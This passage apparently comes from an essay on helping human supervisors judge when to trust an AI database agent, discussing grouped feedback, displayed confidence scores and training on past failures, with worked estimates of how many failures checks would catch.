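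Participants whose estimates got worse because they followed the AI trusted it less with the next couple, and their next estimate tended to be worse. One bad result is a poor reason to distrust an AI on an unrelated case. But with only ten couples, participants had little chance to learn which cases the AI handled badly. Bansal and colleagues found that people can learn this from feedback when the errors follow a simple rule.

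Feedback would probably be more useful if it grouped results by type of job. Suppose the database agent succeeds on 97 per cent of 800 address changes and 70 per cent of 200 currency jobs. A supervisor who knows only the overall success rate of about 92 per cent has no reason to treat the jobs differently, and would find about 17 of the 84 failures by checking 200 jobs at random. A supervisor who knows both rates would check the 200 currency jobs and could find 60 failures.

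### Displayed confidence

A company could show supervisors the system's confidence in each job, because people's own impressions are a poor substitute. A study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, and that their confidence in an answer was a worse guide to its accuracy than the model's internal confidence (UC Irvine, 2025). Steyvers calls the difference between people's calibration and the model's the calibration gap, and the difference in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap.

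*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that choosing the type of explanation to suit the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. This worked for all three models tested, though people's confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the models' own. The researchers measured the improvement by applying the selection rule to answers they had already collected. People who saw only matched explanations for weeks might learn to use them better, or might stop noticing them.

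The accuracy of the confidence scores limits how well this remedy can work. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident, so showing their scores to users would mostly have made the users overconfident too.

A weak confidence score can do harm if it leads supervisors to check fewer jobs. If 100 of 1,000 jobs fail and the score has an AUROC of 0.6, checking the 200 jobs with the lowest scores finds only about 30 of the failures. Checking 400 jobs at random would find about 40, so a supervisor who switched from that method would miss more failures. A company should measure how well the scores separate failures from successes on its own jobs before it displays the scores, and keep checking some high-confidence jobs at random.

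### Training on past failures

Supervisors see too few failures in ordinary work to learn much from them, and those few may have nothing in common. A company could instead collect 40 past failures and show them to supervisors in an afternoon.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect, such as the assembly-line game. The participant who distrusted only small red circles drew too narrow a conclusion from the first few failures. A good training set would therefore include failures that differ in irrelevant ways, such as currency jobs from several countries. It would also include successes that closely resemble the failures, so that supervisors don't reject every job that mentions money. Supervisors also need to know the real failure rate, because a set in which half the jobs fail could make them expect far too many failures.

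Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could cope with a slightly more complicated error boundary if they had a scratchpad that summarised it. For the database agent, the company could put a short list of known weaknesses beside the approval button and revise it after each update. The list would not help if the failures were scattered, and people might not read a long one.

To test the training, the company could give one group of supervisors the 40 failures and their look-alikes, and another group the same amount of time with ordinary jobs. Both groups would then judge new jobs without feedback and estimate how many they had judged correctly. The company would need about 93 judgements of failing jobs in each group to detect a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of failures caught, and more if each person makes several judgements. It should also compare false alarms. If the trained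 group's estimates rise but its judgements don't improve, the result will match the pattern among the better lunar lander players.
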